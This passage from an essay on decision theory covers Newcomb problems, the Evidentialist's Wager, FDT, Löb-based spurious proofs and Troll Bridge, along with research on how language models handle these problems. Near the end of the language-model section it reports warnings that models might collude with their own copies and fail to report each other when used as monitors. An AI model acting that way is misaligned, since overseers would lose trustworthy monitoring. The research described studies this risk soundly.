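The coin also has to be unpredictable in practice. Many computer programs generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the code can work out the sequence. If the attacker can predict the result with probability a, the coin is worth 100(1 − a) − 1. At a = 0.6 that is 39, far better than 10, but at a = 0.9 it is 9, so the robot has lost the injured person without gaining anything.

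In the asymmetric case, the robot must also be willing to follow the coin's result. Leaving aside what it takes to set up, a fair coin is worth 45 whichever shelter the attacker targets. Suppose the coin lands on West and the attacker picked a target at random. Going west is now worth 50 − 10 = 40 and going east is worth 50, so under CDT the robot should ignore the coin and go east. An attacker who foresees this will destroy East. The coin helps only if the robot cannot overrule it, so the engineer has to bind the robot to the result, as Procrastinate's program bound its later routine.

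Setting the odds by copying the equilibrium would be a mistake. If a device sends people east 56.25 per cent of the time, an attacker who knows its odds can destroy East every time, which makes the expected value 0.4375 × 90, or about 39, compared with 45 for a fair coin. The equilibrium describes a belief at which the robot is indifferent, and there is no reason the same number should give the best protection against attack.

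### Whether lives may depend on a coin

In the symmetric case, tossing a coin gives each of the 100 people a 50 per cent chance of survival instead of 10, though it may seem frivolous or a way of avoiding responsibility. They all go to the same shelter, so nobody in the convoy can complain that the coin ignored a stronger claim. Whoever decides to use a coin is still responsible for that decision, and can defend it to the people whose lives depend on it. Only the injured person who dies during the delay has a complaint, and a rescuer might have to accept a similar loss for any precaution that takes time.

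The ten patients have a more serious complaint in the asymmetric case. They are safe if the robot goes east, but a fair coin exposes them to a 50 per cent chance of death for the sake of other people. A consequentialist can compare 45 with 10 and approve of the coin. Someone who thinks that blocking the road amounts to killing the patients may hold that the robot must go east, however many of the 100 are likely to die there. An attacker who knows that the robot follows this rule can easily predict its choice.

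The engineer could compromise by using a coin weighted towards East. If the coin sends the convoy west 25 per cent of the time, and the attacker knows this and destroys East, the patients' risk of death falls to 25 per cent, but so does each of the 100 people's chance of survival. The two figures are equal for any coin that favors East, so reducing the patients' risk reduces the others' chance of survival by the same amount.

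If the robot chooses between shelters by flipping a fair coin, the rescue service can at least tell everyone involved how it will decide. Publishing the rule gives the attacker no advantage, whereas a secret preference for one shelter protects people only until the attacker discovers it.

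## Medicine in boxes filled by a predictor

The attacker at the shelters punished whichever choice it foresaw, but a predictor can also reward one choice and still leave the agent with a good argument for making the other. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) uses a case called Moral Newcomb. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses or none. Each dose saves one life. The agent can take only B or take both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put ten doses in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

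| | Predictor expected one box: B is full | Predictor expected two boxes: B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

This is Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. In the usual version, box A holds $1,000 and box B holds either $1 million or nothing. Philosophers call taking only box B one-boxing and taking both boxes two-boxing.

Let r be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 10r lives, and two-boxing is worth r × 1 + (1 − r) × 11 = 11 − 10r. These are equal when r is 0.55, so EDT recommends one-boxing when r is higher. (With the usual sums of money, the threshold is 0.5005.) If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth 9.9 lives and two-boxing 1.1.

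The CDT analysis is the same as for the flood official's pumps. If p is the probability that B is full, the expected number of lives saved is 10p for taking only B and 10p + 1 for taking both, so taking both saves one more life whatever p is. Taking both is again the only stable decision, but agents who take both usually save fewer lives than those who take only B.

One-boxers point out that if 1,000 people of each kind face the boxes, the one-boxers save about 9,900 lives and the two-boxers about 1,100. Two-boxers answer that the predictor favored the one-boxers before anyone chose. Suppose an experimenter waits until the predictor has filled the boxes, then makes half of the one-boxers take both. Those who take both save an average of 10.9 lives each, while the other one-boxers save 9.9. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes many decision theorists for holding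 strong opinions about which theory is best here without specifying an objective measure of performance, and proposes comparing the theories by expected utility in an explicit causal model. The criticism is fair, but people who disagree about the boxes will probably disagree about the measure too, since counting the lives each group saves favors one-boxing and the experimenter's trial favors two-boxing.

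### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who finds both arguments persuasive may be unsure which theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic person in this position should usually act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. They say the same about FDT, because its recommendations can also depend on links between decisions that do not cause each other.

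The argument starts from disagreement among experts. Causal decision theory (CDT) has more supporters than evidential decision theory (EDT), but well-informed people still defend EDT, so nobody should be close to certain that EDT is false.

The next premise is that an uncertain agent should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake according to it. With a 99 per cent reliable predictor, the choice matters by 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 lives under EDT and by one life under CDT. Let e be the agent's credence in EDT, and suppose that she divides the rest between no other theories and weights each theory's stakes by her credence in it. She should then take one box if

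8.8e > 1 − e,

which means that e must be above 1/9.8, or about 10.2 per cent.

Two cases with a stick of gum support hedging. In the first, an open box holds the gum, and a closed box holds a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected the agent to leave the gum behind. It seems obvious that she should leave the gum. In the second, the open box holds a million doses, and the closed box holds another million and the gum if the predictor expected her to take only the closed box. It seems obvious that she should take both boxes. But if the predictor is practically perfect, EDT recommends taking one box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking two. Hedging explains why the obvious answers differ, because only gum is at stake according to CDT in the first case and according to EDT in the second. MacAskill and colleagues also mention a study they ran with others, in which people were more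 likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

In another case, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct, and reading it costs $5. The agent does better to take one box under EDT and both boxes under CDT, but under either theory she does better to keep her $5 than to buy the book. Yet with lives at stake, it seems reckless not to read it.

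Critics of hedging can say that an agent who is unsure between EDT and CDT should simply follow the theory she finds most probable. She also faces a regress, because she needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty and may be unsure about the rule as well. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this is a major challenge and argue only that if people should hedge, they should generally do what EDT recommends.

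The last premise is that many people who reason like the agent may face similar choices, now or in the distant future, because the universe is probably very large. Her taking one box is some evidence that they will too. Suppose N such people face the same kind of boxes, and her choice to take one box raises the probability that each of them does the same by one percentage point. Each person then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, but nothing under CDT, because she cannot influence them. The credence in EDT that she needs falls to 1/(9.8 + 0.088N).

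| Correlated agents (N) | Credence in EDT above which one-boxing wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% |
| 100 | 5.4% |
| 1,025 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011% |

This works only if she is altruistic. If she cared only about her own patients, the other agents' boxes would not matter to her, and the threshold would stay at 10.2 per cent.

The agents could also be anticorrelated with her, tending to take both boxes when she takes one. MacAskill and colleagues reply that, without some reason to think herself special, she should expect more people to resemble her than to do the opposite. An exact balance between the two groups would be a striking coincidence. If most agents were anticorrelated with her, EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

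The number of people who will ever face such a choice is harder to estimate. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ human lives in the future, but few of those people may meet a reliable predictor. They call the number who will a thorny empirical matter and think their figures are conservative.

### Comparing stakes

Hedging between two theories requires a common scale for comparing what is at stake under each. Such a scale is hard to find for someone unsure whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five. A consequentialist theory and a theory of duties both give an answer, but there is no obvious way to tell under which theory more is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the comparison is much easier for EDT and CDT, because an agent following either theory maximizes expected value, and the theories differ only in the probabilities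 they use. An altruist gets her values from her moral views, so a life counts the same under both.

One objection to this scale is that it unfairly favors some theories. If we assume that average and total utilitarianism agree about the stakes in a world with one person, then in a world with a billion people, giving everyone a little more welfare matters a billion times more under total utilitarianism than under average utilitarianism. Anyone who hedges between the two will therefore generally do what total utilitarianism recommends. Many philosophers consider this a reason to reject the scale.

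MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes favors CDT. In a case they call Evil Twin, box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds $20,000 or nothing. For the agent's donation alone, the stakes are $10,000 under CDT and $9,600 under EDT. But she has an evil twin who always makes the same choice. His boxes hold half as much, and each dollar he donates undoes as much good as a dollar of hers does. His donations leave the stakes at $10,000 under CDT but halve them to $4,800 under EDT.

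This shows that the scale does not favor EDT in every case, but the paper argues that exceptions are rare once there are many correlated agents. If so, someone who is 99 per cent sure of CDT would hardly ever act on it when the theories disagree, which is much of what the objector was worried about.

The problem is worse if the universe is infinite and everything physically possible happens infinitely often. Infinitely many copies of the agent then face the same boxes. Taking one box is evidence that the copies together save infinitely many people, but so is taking two. In the ordinary arithmetic of infinite numbers, these totals are equal, so EDT seems to give no reason to prefer either choice.

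To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues adopt a rule that compares larger and larger regions of space and time around the agent. One option is better than another if it has more expected value in every region beyond a certain size. A region with k perfect copies contains 10k rescued people if they all take one box and k if they all take two, so one-boxing is better. As the region expands, the stakes for EDT grow without limit while those for CDT stay at one life, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favor one-boxing.

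But this rule makes people's locations matter. Moving the people whom anticorrelated agents save closer to the agent can reverse the rule's verdict, even though nobody's welfare has changed. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which two worlds with the same people at the same levels of welfare are equally good. MacAskill and colleagues cite Amanda Askell's argument that if we keep this principle and other plausible assumptions, we cannot compare many infinite worlds. They conclude that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the Wager.

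The result is also hard to accept because it is so strong. The paper introduces hedging for cases where an agent's credences in the theories "aren't very different", but here an agent who thinks EDT has one chance in a trillion of being right must still follow it. Many people reject Pascal's wager for the same reason, and they could take this result as evidence that nobody should hedge when the stakes have no limit.

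### Knowing which act is best

In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, Schwarz argues that altruists, to whom the Wager is addressed, have a special reason to take both boxes. According to objective consequentialism, an agent ought to do whatever would have the best outcome given all the facts, including those she does not know. In Moral Newcomb, B is already full or empty. Taking both boxes would save 11 people instead of 10 if B is full, and one instead of none if it is empty. The agent can therefore know that she objectively ought to take both without knowing what B contains.

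Now suppose her aims are morally perfect, so that she wants exactly what objective consequentialism counts as best. According to EDT, she would be irrational to take both boxes, even though she knows she morally ought to. Schwarz grants that this is not a contradiction, but he thinks a decision theory should avoid it. He adds that the argument does not depend on consequentialism, because almost any sensible moral theory can be restated in terms of better and worse outcomes.

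A one-boxer might reply that what someone rationally ought to do often differs from what she objectively ought to do. Suppose a doctor has a safe drug that would half cure her patient and two others, one that would cure him completely and one that would kill him. If she can't tell which is which, she should give him the safe drug, though she knows it is not the best one. This reply does not answer Schwarz, because the doctor doesn't know which drug she objectively ought to give, whereas the agent with the boxes knows exactly which choice is objectively right.

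A better reply is to question what would happen if she chose differently. Gustafsson argued that if his selfish banker had chosen voluntary work, she would have been more altruistic to begin with. By the same reasoning, if a two-boxer had taken one box, she would have been a different kind of person, and the predictor would probably have filled B. One-boxing would then have had the better outcome, and Schwarz's premise about the objective "ought" would be false. But the agent could reasonably object that she is asking what she can do with these two boxes, and that what the predictor would have put in a different kind of person's boxes doesn't help her patients.

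Schwarz claims that his argument also applies to other theories that recommend one-boxing, including disposition-based decision theory and timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Such theories evaluate an agent's policy, or general way of choosing, so it matters when they evaluate it.

As in the case of the coin at the shelters, causal decision theory (CDT) implies that an engineer should commit a robot to a choice before the predictor inspects it. Here, that means programming the robot to take only one box. Objective consequentialism implies the same whenever this would have the best outcome, so Schwarz's argument is not an objection to evaluating policies at this stage.

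The argument applies once the robot is facing the boxes. If the robot can still depart from its policy, it knows that taking both boxes would save one more person, and a theory on which doing so is irrational has the consequence Schwarz objects to. If it cannot depart from its policy, it has no other option it objectively ought to take, and only the engineer had a real choice.

A defender of policies could apply the same standard to morality and say that an act is right if it belongs to the policy that would have the best results. The two "oughts" then agree again. But the defender gives up the idea that each act should be judged by its own results, and has to explain why morality requires the robot to leave box A's dose behind when it could have saved someone.

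### Copying, reading and simulating a program

Few people are likely to face a predictor who is right about them 99 per cent of the time, but predicting a program that accurately may require only a copy of it. If the program is deterministic, anyone who runs the copy on the same input learns exactly what the original will do. Sometimes a predictor can also find this out by reading the code alone.

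Simulating the robot can change what CDT recommends. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the robot, including everything it sees, and fills B if the simulated robot takes one box. The robot cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes ten doses to appear in the real box B. If it is the original, taking both boxes saves one more person. Under CDT, an altruistic robot with credence s that it is the simulation should take one box if 10s is greater than 1 − s, that is, if s is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With one original and one simulation, a credence of one half seems natural, and CDT then agrees with EDT. The two disagree again if the robot can tell that it is real, or if the predictor only reads its code.

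Many language models choose each word partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the robot takes one box with probability x, and the predictor fills B according to a separate run of the same program. If the robot already knows x, the two runs are like two tosses of a coin with a known bias, and the result of one is no evidence about the other. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. But the expected number of lives saved is 10x + (1 − x), or 1 + 9x, which is highest when x is 1. FDT treats x as the robot's choice, so it recommends always taking one box.

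Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that many AI agents run on the same underlying model, because users tend to pick from the few most capable ones. Even models from different companies make similar errors. When two such agents interact, each resembles the predictor's copy of the other, although nobody set out to predict anything.

### The case for and against FDT

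FDT treats the predictor's copy as another run of the robot's own decision procedure. Box B holds ten doses if that procedure outputs "one box" and none if it outputs "both". With a perfect copy, taking one box saves 10 lives and taking both saves 1. If the predictor instead uses a model of the robot that is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected numbers are 9.9 and 1.1.

EDT gives the same answer here, so the argument for FDT also needs a case where EDT does badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a language model, includes Mythos 5's answer to XOR Blackmail, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). In the system card's version, a scandal would cost the agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the agent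 will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse.

Once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying, because agents who pay lose $100 million and agents who refuse lose $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. Suppose the chance of a scandal is 1 per cent. Agents who would pay get the letter in the other 99 per cent of cases, so their average loss is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 150 = $100.5 million. Agents who would refuse lose an average of only $1.5 million. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing. FDT therefore gives the answer with the better average both here and with the boxes, while EDT and CDT each do so in only one of the two cases.

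One objection to FDT is that it relies on suppositions that are hard to make sense of. If a deterministic program takes both boxes on a certain input, supposing that it takes one box on that input is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54. FDT needs a rule for what else would be different if this mathematical falsehood were true. In Moral Newcomb the answer seems easy, since the copy would have given the same output, but there is no generally accepted rule for harder cases. Some researchers have tried to replace such suppositions with proofs about the program's own code.

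FDT also needs an account of when two programs run the same procedure. Suppose the predictor has no copy and relies on a record showing that 99 per cent of robots with a certain serial number take one box. The record may depend on the robot's procedure, in the sense relevant to FDT, if the factory gave all these robots the same program, but perhaps not if the serial number is only correlated with a battery that happens to be common among one-boxers. The right choice may therefore depend on how the predictor got her information, even when her accuracy and the number of doses are the same. A defender of FDT can reply that this is just the distinction between a prediction and a mere symptom, but real predictors could use both, and then it is unclear what FDT recommends.

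The hardest case for FDT is one in which the robot can see whether B is full. The predictor fills B if she expects the robot to leave A behind when it sees ten doses in B. Suppose the robot sees ten doses. EDT and CDT now both recommend taking both boxes, which saves 11 people. FDT recommends leaving A, so one person dies whom the robot could have saved without harming anyone.

Defenders of FDT can again appeal to averages. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, robots that would leave A when B is full but take A's dose when B is empty save 9.91 people on average, while robots that would always take both save 1.1. These figures are a strong reason to build a robot that leaves A when B is full. They seem a weaker reason for the robot to do so when it can already see the ten doses and no one will ever predict its choices again. If it instead expects to meet many more predictors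 who will learn what it did, taking the extra dose could lead to more deaths later, and leaving A may be the right choice even under CDT.

### Language models on Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some questions test whether a model understands what a given theory recommends, and others test what the model itself would choose where EDT and CDT disagree. Models that understood the theories better tended to agree more with EDT.

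Informal tests gave similar results. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model its author tried took one box. The author warned that different wording might change the answers and that the models' stated reasons may not be their actual ones. A follow-up with models from early 2026 gives its result in its title, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*.

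*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form of the dataset, DTBench, which has 407 questions that test understanding and 130 that test attitudes. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the understanding questions correctly, while random guessing would score 40 per cent. The best models can therefore identify what each theory recommends in almost every case, so these questions no longer distinguish well between those models.

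Anthropic tested several of its recent models on the 2024 dataset and again found that models with better understanding agreed with EDT more often. Both understanding and agreement with EDT also rose when a model spent more computation on its answer. But the models may be agreeing with FDT rather than EDT, since the two theories give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in ten.

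That is suggestive, but only those 12 transcripts distinguish FDT from EDT, and the model itself decided what FDT recommends, without expert labels to check its answers. In the blackmail transcript, Mythos 5 also recognized the problem, named the 2017 paper it came from and inferred the expected answer, so it may have been repeating the published answer instead of working out its own. Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, give less support to the FDT explanation. Cooper, who checked the dataset's answers, reviewed 17 of the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. In her view, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so a preference for FDT would not explain the disagreement on those.

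Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions for each setting. When they said nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

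They explain the results with a simple model of similarity, in which a player who switches actions is matched by the other player with probability b. For example, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and one who cooperates alone gets 0. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperating can expect 2b, compared with 1 for continuing to defect. Switching is better if b is above one half, the same threshold that Kundu and colleagues derive for their game. A player who follows CDT never switches, because the other player's action does not depend causally on their own.

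Six of the nine models roughly fitted this pattern. They always defected at 0 per cent similarity, always cooperated at 100 per cent, and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of its decisions at 80 per cent similarity but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random.

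Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the similarity score came from. Some scores supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence of how another player decides. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognized these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent. Any argument from correlated decisions, including the Wager, works only if one agent's choice is evidence about another's, and most of these models treated a meaningless score as such evidence.

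Training could also push models in the other direction. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning may favor CDT, because many training methods reinforce the actions that cause a high score. Suppose, for example, that a trainer in Moral Newcomb fills B according to one trial run of the model and then scores a hundred attempts at the same boxes. If B is full, attempts that take both boxes score 11 and attempts that take only B score 10. If B is empty, they score 1 and 0. If training reinforces whatever beats the average attempt, the model learns to take both boxes. The trainer then leaves B empty more often, and the typical score falls from about 10 to 1. A trainer who compared the average scores of different models, each with its own trial run, would reward one-boxing instead.

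Whether developers should want models that cooperate with their copies depends on the task. Two copies that run neighboring hospitals could share scarce medicine without negotiating. But a hospital that uses one copy to check another's prescriptions needs the checker to report mistakes. Anthropic warns that models disposed to follow EDT might be harder to use as monitors of themselves, and Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users. If both copies achieved more of their own goals whenever neither reported the other, each could decide not to report without communicating with the other.

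## An agent that reasons by proof about its own program

A program that proves what would follow from each of its possible outputs offers one way to make sense of the suppositions that FDT relies on. Suppose the program has its own source code and a second program that completely describes its situation. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I do *a*, then *n* people survive", and does the act with the highest proved *n*. The proofs are supposed to show which facts depend on its choice, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

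### Moral arguments

A is the agent's program, and U is the program that describes the world and returns the number of survivors. In the case of the medicine boxes, U runs A once to fill box B and once to hand out the doses. Neither program takes any input, so each has only one possible output. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues that the agent can still control U's output. The agent usually can't work out that output in advance, but it can choose which statements about its own decision are true, and so also settle whatever follows from them.

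With a perfect predictor, the agent might prove

(A = one box → U = 10) and (A = both → U = 1).

Nesov calls such a statement a "moral argument" because proving it justifies an act, here taking one box. His own example is about dollars, so the name doesn't imply that lives are at stake.

The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the agent takes one box, "A = both" is false, so the second conditional is vacuously true, whatever number it contains. Nesov thinks this is normally harmless, because an agent that has not yet decided can't prove which conditional is vacuous.

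The method can handle predictors without a special rule. Suppose the predictor runs a different program that always gives the same output as A. An agent that can prove the two outputs equal will see that the contents of B change with its choice, and will take one box, as FDT recommends. It would miss this dependence if it looked only for copies of its own code in U.

### Five or ten lives

A rescue robot can reach a raft with 5 people or a raft with 10, but not both. U therefore returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that faces the same choice between two sums of money. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement

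(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

in which x is greater than y. If it finds one, it returns 5, and otherwise it returns 10. This looks safe, because going to the smaller raft does not save more people. But if the search is long enough, the robot always saves 5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to theories such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs. If such a theory can prove that P would be true if P were provable, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", this is

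□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway, even though its proofs are meant to establish truths. For example, PA can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" unless it can prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel famously showed.

Now let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

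According to its second half, nobody survives if the robot goes to the larger raft. The robot can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the search finds a proof of P, or of another statement in which x is greater than y. In both cases the robot returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The robot does not return 10, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
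5. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the code of A and U.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The search finds a proof, and the robot saves 5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The robot leaves the ten people behind, so "If the robot goes to the larger raft, nobody survives" is true in the logician's sense, in which an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The robot makes its justification true by acting on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the robot has already found a valid proof.

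*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another forum post, suggests that the derivation has a hidden gap. Step 1 assumes only that a proof exists, while step 2 needs the robot's own search to find it. This is a fair objection to the version above, but forms of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length repair the argument if the limit is high enough.

People can have equally absurd beliefs and still choose well. A rescuer who knows she would never leave the ten might be able to imagine leaving them only if she imagines that she has gone blind. She still goes to the larger raft, because her strange belief is about the worse option. The robot's strange belief is about the better option, so acting on it leads the robot to choose the worse one.

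### Changing the order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent saves 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proofs about the results of its actions and take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it quickly finds that going to the larger raft saves 10, so it goes there.

That works only while the honest proof is short. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* points out that a long calculation in the description of the world lengthens the honest proof but not the spurious one. If reaching the larger raft involves complicated currents, an honest proof has to calculate their effect. A spurious proof can ignore them because it relies only on the fact that the robot doesn't go there, so the robot may find the spurious proof first. The same post shows that checking proofs for errors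 doesn't protect the agent, because a malicious helper program can give it a valid proof that makes it choose the worse act.

A better method is to search by outcome, from best to worst. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a procedure that checks whether any option provably leads to the best outcome and, if none does, moves on to the next best. The robot first looks for an act that provably saves 10, and finds the larger raft. A spurious proof that the smaller raft also saves 10 would have to show that the robot won't go there. But the robot would go there if it found such a proof, so if PA is consistent, the proof does not exist.

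This defines the best choice, but no one could run it as a program, because no general method can tell whether a search for a proof will ever succeed. It also fails when chance affects the outcome, since there may be no proof that any act leads to a definite result.

Even when the proofs exist, the agent's ability to predict can be a handicap. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

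The procedure also depends on the agent judging its own options. Suppose it evaluates a machine that always chooses the worst of three acts. PA proves that the machine will not choose the middle act, which vacuously implies that choosing it would lead to the best outcome. The procedure may then recommend the middle act. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent and, if not, how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently.

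### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Another remedy is the "chicken rule". If the agent ever proves that it will not do some act, it does that act at once. Suppose the robot follows this rule and proves P, the statement that nobody survives if it goes to the larger raft. It can also easily prove that ten people survive if it goes there. Together these imply that it won't go, so under the rule it must go. P is then false, so the step from "P is provable" to "P is true" fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

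One reader of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), a forum version of the same material, objected that an agent could examine its code, see that it will choose 10 and stop there. Nesov asked what the agent should do if the examination showed that it will choose 5. An agent needs a response to every finding it might make, including those that turn out to be impossible. If it would respond to this one by choosing 10, then the examination could never have shown that it will choose 5.

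The rule requires a search that also finds the simple consequences of whatever it proves. Garrabrant points out that a program that looks for proofs at random might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take 5". The proof would establish what the program was going to do but would not trigger the rule.

The chicken rule is also awkward for a moral agent because if the robot proves that it won't push a passenger overboard, the rule requires it to push one. A robot with consistent axioms never finds such a proof, but one with a mistake in its axioms might. The rule also means that a consistent robot can never prove that it will keep a promise, even if its designers can prove this from outside.

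### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, is a problem for agents that get the five-and-ten problem right. A troll blows up a bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent is a robot bringing medicine to ten people, with ten passengers on board.

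| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The robot looks for every value it can prove for each act, takes the act with the highest one and stays if there is a tie. Mathematicians almost universally believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. But the robot can argue as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing is worth −10, and suppose the robot crosses.
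2. Staying is provably worth 0, so the robot crosses only if it has also proved that crossing is worth 10.
3. PA can check the steps by which the robot came to cross, so it also proves that the robot crosses. It therefore proves that U is both −10 and 10, which makes it inconsistent.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, so crossing really is worth −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing is worth −10, crossing is worth −10.
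6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing is worth −10, and the robot stays.

An agent that acts only on proof has a good excuse for not crossing, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Demski objects that the agent should be unsure whether the bridge would hold, but instead it proves that crossing would end in disaster, as if stepping onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

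One reader thought the argument sane, reasoning that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski answered that a chess player has to work out what follows from a strange move before calling it insane. If she assumes that only a bad player would make the move, and that a bad player would then blunder, she may reject a good move merely because she is inclined to reject it.

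In Demski's second version, staying is clearly a mistake. The robot now weighs probabilities, is certain of whatever it can prove, and follows a form of the chicken rule that makes it take any action to which it assigns zero probability. The troll blows up the bridge only if the robot crosses because of that rule. If the robot gave this a 1 per cent chance, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it should cross. Instead, a similar argument makes it certain that crossing is worth −10. It would stay even if an explosion were worth only −0.000001.

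The chicken rule therefore blocks one kind of bad proof but allows another. Demski calls this a catch-22, because dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common. Even if such trolls never exist, the case is a serious objection to the rule as an account of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

### Probabilities and exploration

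The robot at the bridge needed the chicken rule because probabilities also cause a problem for acts the agent knows it won't do. The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain it won't do A. A natural reply is that no real machine can be certain of this, because its hardware might fail.

Demski and Garrabrant answer that the agent might then expect the wrong things. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines itself damaged and expects the other bad results of damage. It therefore goes left, even if the right path is better for a working robot.

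With exploration, the agent does each act now and then, at moments it cannot predict, and learns from the results. The robot would eventually find that ten people survive when it goes to the larger raft. But if it explores in 2 per cent of 1,000 such rescues and picks a raft at random each time, it will go to the smaller raft about ten times, and about 50 people will die who could have lived. The robot also cannot learn from some acts, such as switching itself off.

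Garrabrant suggests that a robot with a source of random numbers would almost never need to explore if it learned instead from simulated worlds in which the numbers came out differently. This would save most of the 50 people. But it works only if nobody else in the robot's environment learns from those simulated worlds, because anyone who did might reward or punish the robot for what it did there.

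Exploration can also mislead the agent. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might do the agent no harm, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. If the agent concludes that stealing benefits it and makes it a policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and refuse to hire it.

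The troll can also count random exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Demski describes a learning agent that may cross safely for a long time and seem to learn that the bridge is safe, until it discovers the proof by Löb's theorem and stops. An agent that learned only by trial and error would keep crossing if it had started out confident enough. The agent that also reasons logically does worse because it gives a proof more weight than its record of safe crossings.

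### Supposing an act from outside

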